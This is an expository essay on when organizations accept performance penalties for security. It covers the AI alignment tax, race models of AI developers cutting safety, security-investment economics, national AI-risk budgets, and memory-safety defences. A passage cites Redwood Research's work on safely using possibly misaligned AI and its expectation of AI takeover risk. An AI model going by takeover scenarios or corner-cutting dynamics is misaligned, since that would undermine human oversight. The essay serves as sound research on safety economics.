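# When organizations accept large performance penalties for control and security

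## What counts as paying for control or security

Intelligence agencies and armed forces commonly keep secret material on separate networks with no internet connection, and accept duplicate equipment and slower work as a result. In 2025 Canonical, which distributes the Ubuntu version of the Linux operating system, made the opposite choice. It dropped one layer of protection against a known processor flaw to regain up to 20 percent of speed in some graphics-chip computations, according to Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025).

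Both organizations faced a performance penalty, meaning the speed, capability, money or time that an actor gives up to gain control, security or safety. Aircraft makers, weapons designers and governments that build their own technology face it too. Their record bears on the open question of whether developers and states will accept a penalty to get AI systems that reliably do what people intend, and checks that catch the systems that don't. The record is easy to misread, because a system can be expensive, slow and secure for reasons that have little to do with anyone wanting security.

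### Four forms of penalty

Penalties come in four main forms, shown here with invented figures.

| Form | Without the protection | With the protection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime overhead | A job takes 100 seconds | The job takes 120 seconds | 20 percent |
| Money | A component costs $1 million | It costs $1.3 million | $300,000, or 30 percent |
| Delay | A product ships in March | It ships in June | Three months |
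| Capability forgone | A system completes 90 of 100 tasks | It completes 84 | Six tasks in every 100 |

Runtime overhead is the extra computing time a protection adds, as a percentage of the running time without it. A reported "20 percent gain" from removing a protection can mean two different overheads. If the machine does 20 percent more work per hour, the overhead was 20 percent. If the running time falls by 20 percent, from 100 seconds to 80, the overhead was 25 percent, because the 20 extra seconds are divided by 80.

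Organizations can often convert one form of penalty into another. They can buy more machines to offset a runtime overhead, or hire more staff to shorten a delay. Lost capability is harder to convert, since more hardware can't give an isolated network live access to the internet. Penalties can also be one-time or recurring. The component in the table costs an extra $300,000 once, while a 20 percent overhead on a computing bill of $10 million a year costs $2 million every year.

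### The alignment tax

In AI, this penalty is called the alignment tax, or safety tax. It is the extra cost of an AI system that reliably does what it should, compared with one that may not. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial, points out that the word "tax" is misleading, since the cost includes developers' time, additional computing and lost performance as well as money. One part of it is the oversight cost, which covers checking, monitoring and restricting a system in use.

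markovial expects the alignment tax to fall somewhere between two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano popularized the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* quotes Christiano describing it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". A summary posted beneath his slides, under the title *AI alignment landscape*, limits the tax to alignment, meaning whether the system is trying to do what people want, and excludes competence. On that reading, money that a developer spends to make a medical model more accurate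 is ordinary product development, even if patients are safer for it.

Christiano distinguished between finding ways to pay the tax and reducing it. Paying it involves persuading companies and governments to accept the penalty, or helping them coordinate so that none of them bears it alone. Reducing it involves advancing the kinds of AI that are already easier to align, or making existing kinds easier to align. Let *t* be the penalty for a given protection, and let *w* be an actor's willingness to pay, the largest penalty it would accept for that protection. The actor adopts the protection when *t* ≤ *w*. Technical research lowers *t*. Persuasion raises *w*, and coordination can too, because a company may accept a penalty that its rivals share but refuse to bear the same penalty alone.

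In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds. Performance taxes are losses in what a model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. Development taxes are the effort and expense of alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. Time-to-deployment taxes are the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has learned little beyond predicting text, into a sufficiently aligned one. The alignment work for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about nine months, but by the time of Leike's post the company could reuse enough code and data to get a fairly good model in three. Leike's rough guess for the development tax on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost.

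Leike also proposed expressing lost performance as a tax. If the aligned model needs T percent more computing per task to match the unaligned one, the tax is T percent. If the developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If a tenth of tasks need four answers and the rest need one, the model runs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times per task on average, so the tax is 30 percent. (Leike's post gives 40 percent, but that counts all four runs as extra, although the unaligned model would have needed one of them.) The average stays low because most tasks need no extra computing, a possibility that *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* explores further.

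The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that alignment training sometimes raised benchmark scores, and that human raters on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. A developer who aligns a model because customers like it better gives up nothing, so the decision isn't evidence of what that developer would sacrifice.

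### When the same penalty matters more or less

How much a penalty hurts depends on what the actor is competing over. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates performance, cost and date, a division close to Leike's, and applies it to imagined futures. In one, AI improves so explosively that whoever gets there first takes control, so a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. In another, AI spreads through the economy over decades. A 100-day delay matters little there, but small differences in cost and quality accumulate and eventually decide which designs prevail.

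Leike draws a similar contrast within the present industry. Customers who reach language models through a programming interface can switch suppliers easily, so in a competitive market even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive. A laboratory that uses AI to do alignment research can tolerate a far larger tax, because the system doing the research has no competitor. If the computing for that research would cost 1 percent of the next model's development budget before any tax, a 1,000 percent tax would add another 10 percent, for a total of 11 percent. Leike thought that a tenfold or even hundredfold penalty could be acceptable, provided the research doesn't leave the next model with a heavier tax than its predecessor, which would make the penalties compound from one generation to the next. A percentage penalty is therefore a poor measure of willingness to pay unless the base is known.

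The tax can also change over time. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) treats it as the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capability, which varies as a technology grows more powerful. Some problems, such as making building materials fire-resistant, have a solution that engineers find once and then apply cheaply. Others, such as computer security, keep growing with the technology and require continuing investment. Many combine the two, with spending that peaks and then falls to a lower permanent level. The required spending also depends on how much risk people will tolerate, so a single technology has a different curve for each level of risk.

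Willingness to pay depends on the shape of the tax curve as well as its height. Cotton-Barratt expects that a tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent would be relatively easy to bear, while one that reached a thousand times the spending on capability would require very serious coordination. A sudden rise may be harder to meet than a gradual one, and a one-off effort may find more support than a permanent tax, which competitors have years to erode. Cotton-Barratt presents these ideas as conjectures, but they suggest a check on historical cases, because heavy spending in one emergency doesn't show that an organization would spend the same share every year.

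### Four situations that look alike

Suppose four companies run the same processor, which is 30 percent slower than the best on the market. The first could buy the faster chip but prefers a design that its own engineers can inspect. The second works under a regulator that forbids the faster chip. The third would switch to it, but sanctions stop the seller from shipping. The fourth receives a government grant that covers the whole difference. An outside observer sees the same chip and the same 30 percent loss of speed in all four companies.

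Only the company that chose freely has directly shown that it is willing to accept a loss for control or security. It could have used the faster chip, but it turned it down and bore the loss itself. If it had lacked that alternative or had not borne the loss, we could not draw this conclusion.

A penalty that a regulator requires is evidence that the regulator, and the legislature and public behind it, judged the protection worth imposing. It also shows whether the industry can function under that penalty, which its members may have denied beforehand. Anything a company does beyond the rule counts as its own choice. If the rule reduces performance by 10 percent and the company accepts a 15 percent reduction, the last five points are voluntary. Lobbying for a binding rule is less direct evidence of what a company would accept. Leike argues that in a highly competitive market no company can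 sustain a significant alignment tax unless someone enforces common standards. If so, some firms that refuse a penalty on their own would accept it if their competitors had to as well, so their refusals understate their willingness.

Sanctions and shortages show how large a substitute's penalty is and whether people can work with it. They also show that the buyer prefers a slow chip to none, but not that the buyer would choose it over a fast one, which becomes clearer when supply returns. A buyer who was only enduring the penalty goes back to the import, while one who keeps the domestic product has begun to choose it. Money already spent on the switch, or fear of another cutoff, may partly explain that choice.

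When someone else pays, the choice shows the payer's priorities. The recipient shows its own only by accepting what the grant doesn't cover, such as staff time or lost speed. TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025) carries an abstract in which two law professors, Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, argue that tax policy could become a powerful tool for developing safer AI. If governments acted on that argument, and a laboratory did more safety research in return for a tax break, the extra research would mainly show what the treasury was willing to spend. How much of it continued after the tax break expired would be better evidence of the laboratory's own priorities.

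Real cases mix these situations, and the same penalty can be voluntary at one level of an organization and compulsory at another. For example, a government may choose to make its ministries use domestic software, but the clerks who wait for it to load have no choice. Any claim about willingness to accept a penalty has to identify who made the decision, who experienced the penalty and what alternatives they had.

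### What choices reveal, and about whom

Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, because it judges an actor's priorities by its choices rather than its statements. It suits this subject because statements in favour of safety are easy to make, so budgets are the better guide to priorities. Eyal and Arbel, in the abstract on TaxProf Blog, complain that AI safety receives "paltry budgets and safety-washing initiatives", meaning gestures that look like safety work.

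Even when an organization chooses freely, a single decision gives only a bound on the performance penalty it would tolerate. An agency that accepts a 30 percent penalty might have accepted a larger one. If it later rejects an equally effective protection with an 80 percent penalty, its limit lies somewhere between the two, provided its circumstances have not changed. Most historical cases record one of these decisions, and few record both.

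An actor may refuse a protection because it cares little about the harm, thinks the harm unlikely or doubts that the protection works, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. Canonical's developers, for example, removed a layer that they considered redundant while the operating system's core kept its own defence, so their decision shows only that they put a low value on a second barrier. Accepting a cost can be ambiguous too, since a domestic chip programme may serve employment or national prestige as well as security, in which case only part of its cost is a payment for control.

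Whether an organization pays for protection also depends on how much of the harm would be an externality, meaning harm that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose an attack has expected losses of $10 million a year, of which $2 million would fall on a software company and $8 million on its customers. A protection that costs $5 million a year and prevents the entire loss would save the company and its customers $5 million a year overall, but would leave the company $3 million worse off if it paid the full cost. If the company declines, its decision reflects only its own fifth of the expected loss. AI developers are in a similar position whenever an accident would mostly harm outsiders. An army that protects its own war plans bears much more of the loss itself, so its spending is an uncertain guide to what a commercial laboratory would do.

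### The systems nobody sees

Everything above assumes that an observer can find the relevant choices, but the available record is a biased sample of them. Protective systems that survived despite large performance penalties have budgets, manuals and proud engineers. Systems that their sponsors cancelled left fewer records, and those that organizations assessed on paper and rejected left almost none. Suppose that 100 organizations consider a protection with a 50 percent penalty, ten adopt it and six of the ten abandon it within a few years. A historian who studies only the four that kept it will find that all of them thought the penalty worth accepting, although they are only 4 percent of the organizations that considered it.

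This selection problem biases estimates of both sides of the inequality *t* ≤ *w*. Organizations that adopt a protection tend to value it unusually highly, so they would accept a larger penalty than most organizations would. They also tend to face a smaller penalty. If a safeguard slows one company's software by 5 percent and another's by 60 percent, probably only the first will install it, and a survey of users will then put the slowdown at 5 percent.

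Some distortions make these sacrifices look rarer than they are. Secrecy hides protections that governments maintain despite large penalties, and once a safeguard becomes universal, people stop counting it as a sacrifice. Switching a protection off is also more likely to make news than leaving it on for another year. The best corrections come from records that include refusals: rejected budget requests, waivers from security rules, cancelled programmes, and surveys that count every organization eligible to adopt a protection as well as those that did. Such records are scarce, and without them a collection of famous secure systems can show that some actors accepted a large penalty, but not how often actors in their position would.

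## Economic models of how much an actor should pay

The historical record rarely shows the largest penalty an actor would have accepted. Economic models instead calculate what a consistent decision-maker would pay, given its losses, its rivals and how well the protection works. The answers range from nothing to more than a tenth of national income, mainly because the models differ over whose losses count and what a rival gains when another actor slows down.

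### One firm protecting itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a firm deciding how much more to spend on protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. The firm's vulnerability, *v*, is the probability that an attack would succeed without the extra spending. Its potential loss, *L*, is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks. A firm that does nothing therefore expects to lose *vL*. If it spends *z*, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from *v* to *S*, and the firm's net benefit is

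(*v* − *S*)*L* − *z*.

The firm should keep spending on security until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. That point depends on how quickly the probability of a breach, *S*, falls as spending, *z*, rises. Gordon and Loeb examined two classes of formula, *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), in which *v* is the probability of a breach without the added spending, and α and β measure how productive the spending is. For both classes, the best level of spending is at most 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the loss expected without it.

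A company with *v* = 0.2 and *L* = $100 million expects to lose $20 million, so its ceiling is about $7.4 million. Under the second formula, each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability of a successful attack by the same proportion. The company should spend nothing if that proportion is tiny, and little if it is large, because a small sum then removes most of the risk. Spending is highest in between, at $7.4 million, which lowers the probability from 20 percent to 7.4 percent and the expected loss by $12.6 million. Under the first formula with β = 1, the ceiling is 25 percent of the expected loss, or $5 million.

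Under the second formula, a firm may be right to spend nothing on its most vulnerable system. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, the firm should spend only if its vulnerability lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, protection achieves too little to justify its cost. Low spending on a system therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the firm considers it a low priority.

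The 37 percent figure has become a rule of thumb, but it doesn't always hold. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it applied to every formula that met their conditions, which require that more spending always helps, but by less and less. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* presents formulas that meet these conditions and justify spending up to 50 percent of the expected loss. Kjell Hausken had already found formulas that justify spending more than 37 percent, but they departed further from the original model. In Willemson's main example, a finite sum buys complete protection. Suppose that sum is $20 million for the company above, and the remaining probability of a successful attack is close to 0.2 × (1 − *z*/20)², where *z* is spending in millions of dollars. The company should then spend about $10 million, which leaves a 5 percent chance that an attack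 succeeds. Relaxing one technical condition about smoothness allows the best level of spending to approach 100 percent of the expected loss, because each dollar removes almost as much risk as the one before and there is little reason to stop early.

The more general limit is *vL*, the whole expected loss. Even this limit applies only to a risk-neutral firm, one that treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million. For this reason, Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They also assume that new protection has no fixed cost, although an isolated network or a mathematical proof may require a large outlay before it protects anything. Measurements showing that protection works only above some minimum budget would count against the 37 percent rule. If a firm knowingly spent more than its expected loss, that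 would suggest that it was not risk-neutral or that it feared a loss the analyst had missed.

### Harm to outsiders

*L* includes only the firm's own losses. If a successful attack on the same company would also cost its customers $400 million, the company's ceiling would still be $7.4 million, because its own loss and its vulnerability would be unchanged. Someone who counted both losses, $500 million in total, and faced the same returns to spending as in the $7.4 million case would spend $19.2 million and reduce the probability of a successful attack to about 1.5 percent.

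The gap closes only if something, such as lawsuits, fines or lost business, makes the company bear its customers' losses. One way to test this is to compare companies with similar private losses. Their spending should not rise with the harm that an accident would do to others. If it does, conscience, reputation or fear of regulation is affecting their decisions.

### Races that reward cutting corners

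Gordon and Loeb's firm loses only money when it pays for protection, but a developer in a race can also lose the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The team with the highest score always wins, and its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

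A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose the same *s*, and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, because either system would have worked with probability *s*, and the team prefers its own success by *e*. The gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. Against that, the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost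 balance when

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A larger µ makes it safer, since cutting corners then does less to overcome differences in skill.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

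| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

The outcome in every row is worse when teams know how they compare with their rivals. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

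This result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule with a probability. It calls a race decisive when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. A lead of half a unit gives a 62 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent when it is 10. States that learn they are far apart in capabilities compete less, while states that learn they are close together drastically reduce safety. The first effect is larger except in highly decisive races, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. The paper cites Albert Einstein as a case where ignorance of a rival fed a race. He later regretted supporting the atomic bomb and said he would have done nothing for it had he known that Germany would fail to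 build one.

A change in one assumption therefore reversed the advice about secrecy. In *information in risky technology races*, a summary of this work, the modellers warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own. The shared premise that safety reduces performance is easier to check. If developers that test longer win as often as those that test less, or if customers reward the safer product, the pressure to skimp on safety is weaker than these models assume.

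Race models differ on how the size of the disaster affects caution. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a worse disaster makes teams more careful because it lowers the bottom of the scale on which they value outcomes, so a rival's success looks relatively better and *e* shrinks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for a catastrophe that would harm all competitors equally.

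A simplified version shows why. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a system that would cause a catastrophe with probability *p*, and a developer could deploy an equally dangerous one first. If the developer deploys, it wins a prize *V* with probability 1 − *p* and suffers a loss *D* with probability *p*. If it waits, it wins nothing and still suffers *D* with probability *p*. Deploying is better by (1 − *p*)*V* regardless of *D*, so a larger catastrophe makes the expected outcome worse without deterring the developer. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational actors deploy at an expected loss, and finds that this region grows with *D*.

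The cancellation works only if waiting leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged. If the developer's restraint would lower that probability from *p* to *q*, a term (*p* − *q*)*D* counts in favour of waiting, and a large enough *D* makes waiting the better choice. Tan contrasts this result with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan models developers already in it. It would be evidence against Tan's account if a developer held back because the shared danger had grown, while its rival kept going and its own legal exposure stayed the same. Tan proposes liability that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system, because a private cost doesn't cancel. Tan also proposes an agreement to share the winner's gains,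 which would reduce the loss from coming second.

### When cheaper safety buys more performance

When competition makes safety too expensive, reducing the alignment tax may not help. The safety-performance tradeoff model, by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, shows how this can happen. Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager on an interactive version, describes a scenario in which a research breakthrough makes many AI systems cheap to align. Every company learns of it, yet some years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

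The model starts from a frontier, the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. Suppose a company sells a system with a performance of 100 and a 5 percent risk of disaster. After a safety breakthrough, it could keep the performance at 100 and reduce the risk to 2 percent, or raise the performance to 120 and keep the risk at 5 percent. If its rivals choose 120, it may have to do the same, and the breakthrough then produces better AI but no extra safety. Economists call this risk compensation. People who use seatbelts and bicycle helmets also take somewhat more risk, but they lose only part of the protection. Competition makes the effect stronger, because a company that keeps the extra safety can lose to one that trades it for performance.

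Risk compensation stops when performance can't practically rise any further. If 100 is the highest performance that current technology can deliver, the company in the example can't trade its new safety for more performance, and the risk falls to 2 percent. The companies at this limit are the reckless ones, since they have already given up safety to get there. Modeling Cooperation therefore suggests that small safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety. Companies that care somewhat are still holding some performance back, and a small improvement may tempt them to stop holding it back. A very large improvement helps in either case, because it brings every company to the limit.

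This argument works only if the limit stays fixed. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that if safety research also leads to new capabilities, the limit moves outward and some compensation returns. The group also says that a safety breakthrough could in theory raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that are highly unlikely to apply in practice. The central result depends on the claim that companies use safety gains to increase performance. If a cheap safety technique spread through the industry and accidents became rarer while companies used their systems much as before, that would be evidence against the claim.

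The two quantities in the inequality *t* ≤ *w* don't fully determine the risk, because a company may adopt the cheaper protection, as the inequality predicts, and then accept more danger elsewhere.

### The price of computing power

Governments and cloud companies can also change what AI development costs. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked whether dearer computing power would make a race safer. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If *y* is the amount it uses for performance and *x* the amount it uses for safety, then

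performance: *p* = *B* · *y*^β

safety: *s* = *A* · *x*^α / *p*^θ.

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how well safety and performance grow with computing power. Safety, *s*, is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so *s* = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance.

The important quantity is θ (theta), which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ = 0, a more capable system is no harder to make safe. If θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds that the system is safe unless the developer spends more on safety. A negative θ means more capable systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate a small or absent penalty, since few people would buy one that performed well but was unsafe.

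If a developer multiplies both *x* and *y* by *c*, its safety changes by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, quadrupling the computing power for both uses lowers that chance to about 86 percent when θ = 1.5 and raises it to about 93 percent when θ = 0.5. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold, θ = α/β, when identical developers compete and adjust their spending to one another. A higher price for computing power makes the outcome safer if θ is above this threshold and more dangerous if θ is below it.

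The findings on competition are mixed. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can do harm by provoking the others to take more risks. Helping the more careful developer can do harm in the same way, unless its competitor thinks safety takes almost no effort. The benefit of a dominant developer also depends on the assumption that developers only want to win. A developer that values faster progress for its own sake might use its lead to go even faster.

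Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model by hand, so they tested these claims by computer at many combinations of values and describe them as robust observations, not strict mathematical results. The main weakness is that nobody has measured θ well. In work by Yuntao Bai and others, language models trained only to be helpful and models trained also to be harmless improved similarly with size, which Jensen and colleagues cite as a possible sign that safety can keep pace. If that pattern continued in much more capable systems, raising the price of computing power would no longer be justified as a safety measure. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

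### A tax that rises and falls

The same equations are related to Owen Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions, which describe how the ratio of safety spending (*x*) to capability spending (*y*) must change as a technology advances. To keep *s* constant as *y* grows, a developer must increase *x* in proportion to *y*^(θβ/α). The required tax, *x*/*y*, is then proportional to *y*^(θβ/α − 1).

When α and β are equal and θ = 1.5, a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for performance raises the required tax tenfold, for example from 1 percent to 10 percent. When θ = 0.5, the same increase cuts the tax to a tenth, for example from 10 percent to 1 percent. The tax again rises when θ is above α/β and falls when it is below. A developer that needs only a small safety tax today could therefore need a much larger one later, even if its willingness to pay never changes.

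If θ, α and β are fixed, the tax always rises, always falls or stays constant. For the tax to peak, safety must first become harder relative to capability and later easier, perhaps because researchers solve a central problem. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Today's spending is weak evidence of whether developers and governments would pay the tax at that point.

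Each level of risk has its own curve, so the curves also show how much risk remains at a given budget. If the world will spend at most 10 percent, it won't maintain a curve's level of safety wherever that curve rises above 10 percent. The approach depends on researchers being able to estimate how much spending a given level of safety requires. For AI, their estimates may be far apart. If several generations of systems stayed equally safe on a constant share of spending, that would be evidence against a peak in the range those systems cover.

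### Who applies the pressure

All these models treat safety as a quantity that an actor buys. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, examines when this accurately describes an AI developer in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. It distinguishes between a developer's safety technology and its safety budget. Better technology gives the developer more safety for each unit of usefulness lost, while a bigger budget means the developer will give up more usefulness. This closely matches Paul Christiano's distinction between reducing the alignment tax and paying it.

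Redwood Research uses the term "rushed reasonable developer" for a developer that shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but can't stop, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and would be dangerous if it caught up. This developer adopts the measures that remove the most risk for the resources they require. Improving its capabilities can make it safer, because a longer lead gives it more time for precautions, although this effect weakens as discoveries leak to rivals.

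The description also fits some developers that care much less about the risk. If valued employees threaten to quit, management may agree to safety measures up to some total cost and let the employees choose them. The employees will pick the most effective ones, and because they work there, they can check that the company follows through.

The assumption that developers choose safeguards efficiently fails when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs or priorities differ from the developer's. Suppose a developer is willing to give up ten units of usefulness. One safeguard reduces usefulness by four units and risk by four percentage points, and another reduces usefulness by six units and risk by three points. A third reduces usefulness by eight units and risk by only one point, but the public has heard of it. An efficient developer would use the first two and reduce risk by seven points.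 If the developer is trying to satisfy the public instead, it would use the third, giving up eight units of usefulness rather than ten for a seventh of the risk reduction. The size of a performance penalty is therefore a poor guide to how much safety it provides.

Redwood Research thinks this kind of pressure is plausibly more important than the simple bargain with employees. In principle, a regulator could restore efficiency by capping the total risk and letting companies decide how to meet the cap. Redwood Research doubts this will happen, because it expects companies to impose perhaps a 10 or 20 percent risk of AI takeover per year, and a government that believed those figures would demand far more drastic action than a cap. Advocates may therefore have to judge each proposal by whether a company can be made to adopt it, which depends on its cost and on how easily outsiders can understand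 and verify it.

Redwood Research's account depends on the order in which developers adopt safeguards. The idea of a general safety budget would apply more widely than Redwood Research believes if a company under heavy outside pressure still chose the measures its own safety researchers rated most cost-effective. It would apply less widely if a company led by people who worry about AI risk refused a cheap, effective safeguard while adopting a costly, weak one.

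### What society as a whole should spend

A developer's safety budget reflects its own priorities and those of whoever can put pressure on it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones calculated the budget for a society that counts the life of everyone now alive. American government agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

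What a society should spend also depends on whether spending works. In the baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction, and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would achieve half of the possible reduction. Jones finds that society should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Other assumptions give different shares:

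| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP achieves a fifth of the possible reduction | 7.2% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Society also values one future generation the size of today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values chosen at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

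In Jones's model, society should spend nothing if the product of three numbers is less than 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the lives at stake, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1 percent. Good evidence that the risk is that small, or that safety research hardly reduces it, would therefore overturn Jones's conclusion, but choosing between $5 million and $15 million as the value of a life would not.

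This budget is far larger than a company's. At $100,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, it comes to $34 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion that faced the same 1 percent risk and counted only its own value would have an expected loss of $10 billion. Adding the lives of 100,000 employees and shareholders at Jones's rate would bring the total to $20 billion, less than a thousandth of the national figure. Jones considers the outcome without intervention almost certainly inefficient and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

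## What mainstream computing deploys and what it switches off

Commercial computing provides a test of these models because engineers can measure a protection's performance penalty and the law seldom requires anyone to accept it. Makers of operating systems, browsers and processors choose which protections to ship, and their customers can switch many of them off. Researchers have also recorded protections that the industry rejected, and such records are scarce in other fields.

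### The 10 percent pattern

Much of the software on ordinary computers is written in C or C++, in which the programmer must make sure that each read or write stays within the right piece of memory. A program finds its data through pointers, which are memory addresses. In a memory-corruption attack, the attacker exploits a bug to push a pointer past the end of its data, or to use one after the program has released the memory for another purpose, and then overwrites whatever lies there. The usual target is an address that determines which instructions run next, because replacing it gives the attacker control of the program. Changing ordinary data, such as a variable that records whether the user is an administrator, can also be enough.

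Checking every use of a pointer could stop memory-corruption attacks, but the checks slow programs down. In *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013) surveyed three decades of proposed defences and asked why so few had reached ordinary computers. They concluded that protections with an overhead above roughly 10 percent tend not to be widely adopted. Some people in industry put the limit at 5 percent, and the rules of a Microsoft prize for new defences supported that view.

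SoftBound, which records the limits of the data behind each pointer and checks them at every use, slowed programs by 67 percent on average. Baggy Bounds Checking, which pads each piece of data to a standard size so that the checks run faster, still cost 60 percent. Neither came into general use. These are some of the other protections in the comparison:

| Protection | Average overhead | Highest overhead | In use in 2013 |
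|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBound with CETS (complete memory safety) | 116% | 300% | No |
| Control-flow integrity, original version | 16% | 45% | No |
| Full address randomization on 32-bit Linux | 10% | 26% | No |
| Shadow stack (a second copy of return addresses) | 5% | 12% | No |
| Stack cookies (a secret value that reveals an overflow) | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Standard address randomization | 0% | 0% | Yes |
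| Blocking the execution of data | 0% | 0% | Yes |

Szekeres and colleagues inferred the threshold by comparing 14 protections. For each one, they recorded the overhead its developers had reported on standard processor benchmarks and whether people used it in practice. The four in use had an average overhead of about zero, while the other ten ranged from 5 to 116 percent. Since no protection with a substantial average overhead was in use, the data would fit a limit of 2 percent at least as well as one of 10 percent. The developers had also tested on different machines and sometimes with different programs, so the researchers treat the figures as rough estimates.

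Nine of the ten unused protections had compatibility problems as well as performance overhead. Some, for example, raised false alarms when a protected program called an older, unprotected library. Szekeres and colleagues considered the overhead of two of the nine low and blamed compatibility for their failure. Only Baggy Bounds Checking had no listed compatibility problem, but its 60 percent overhead is too high to help show whether the limit on acceptable overhead is 5, 10 or 20 percent.

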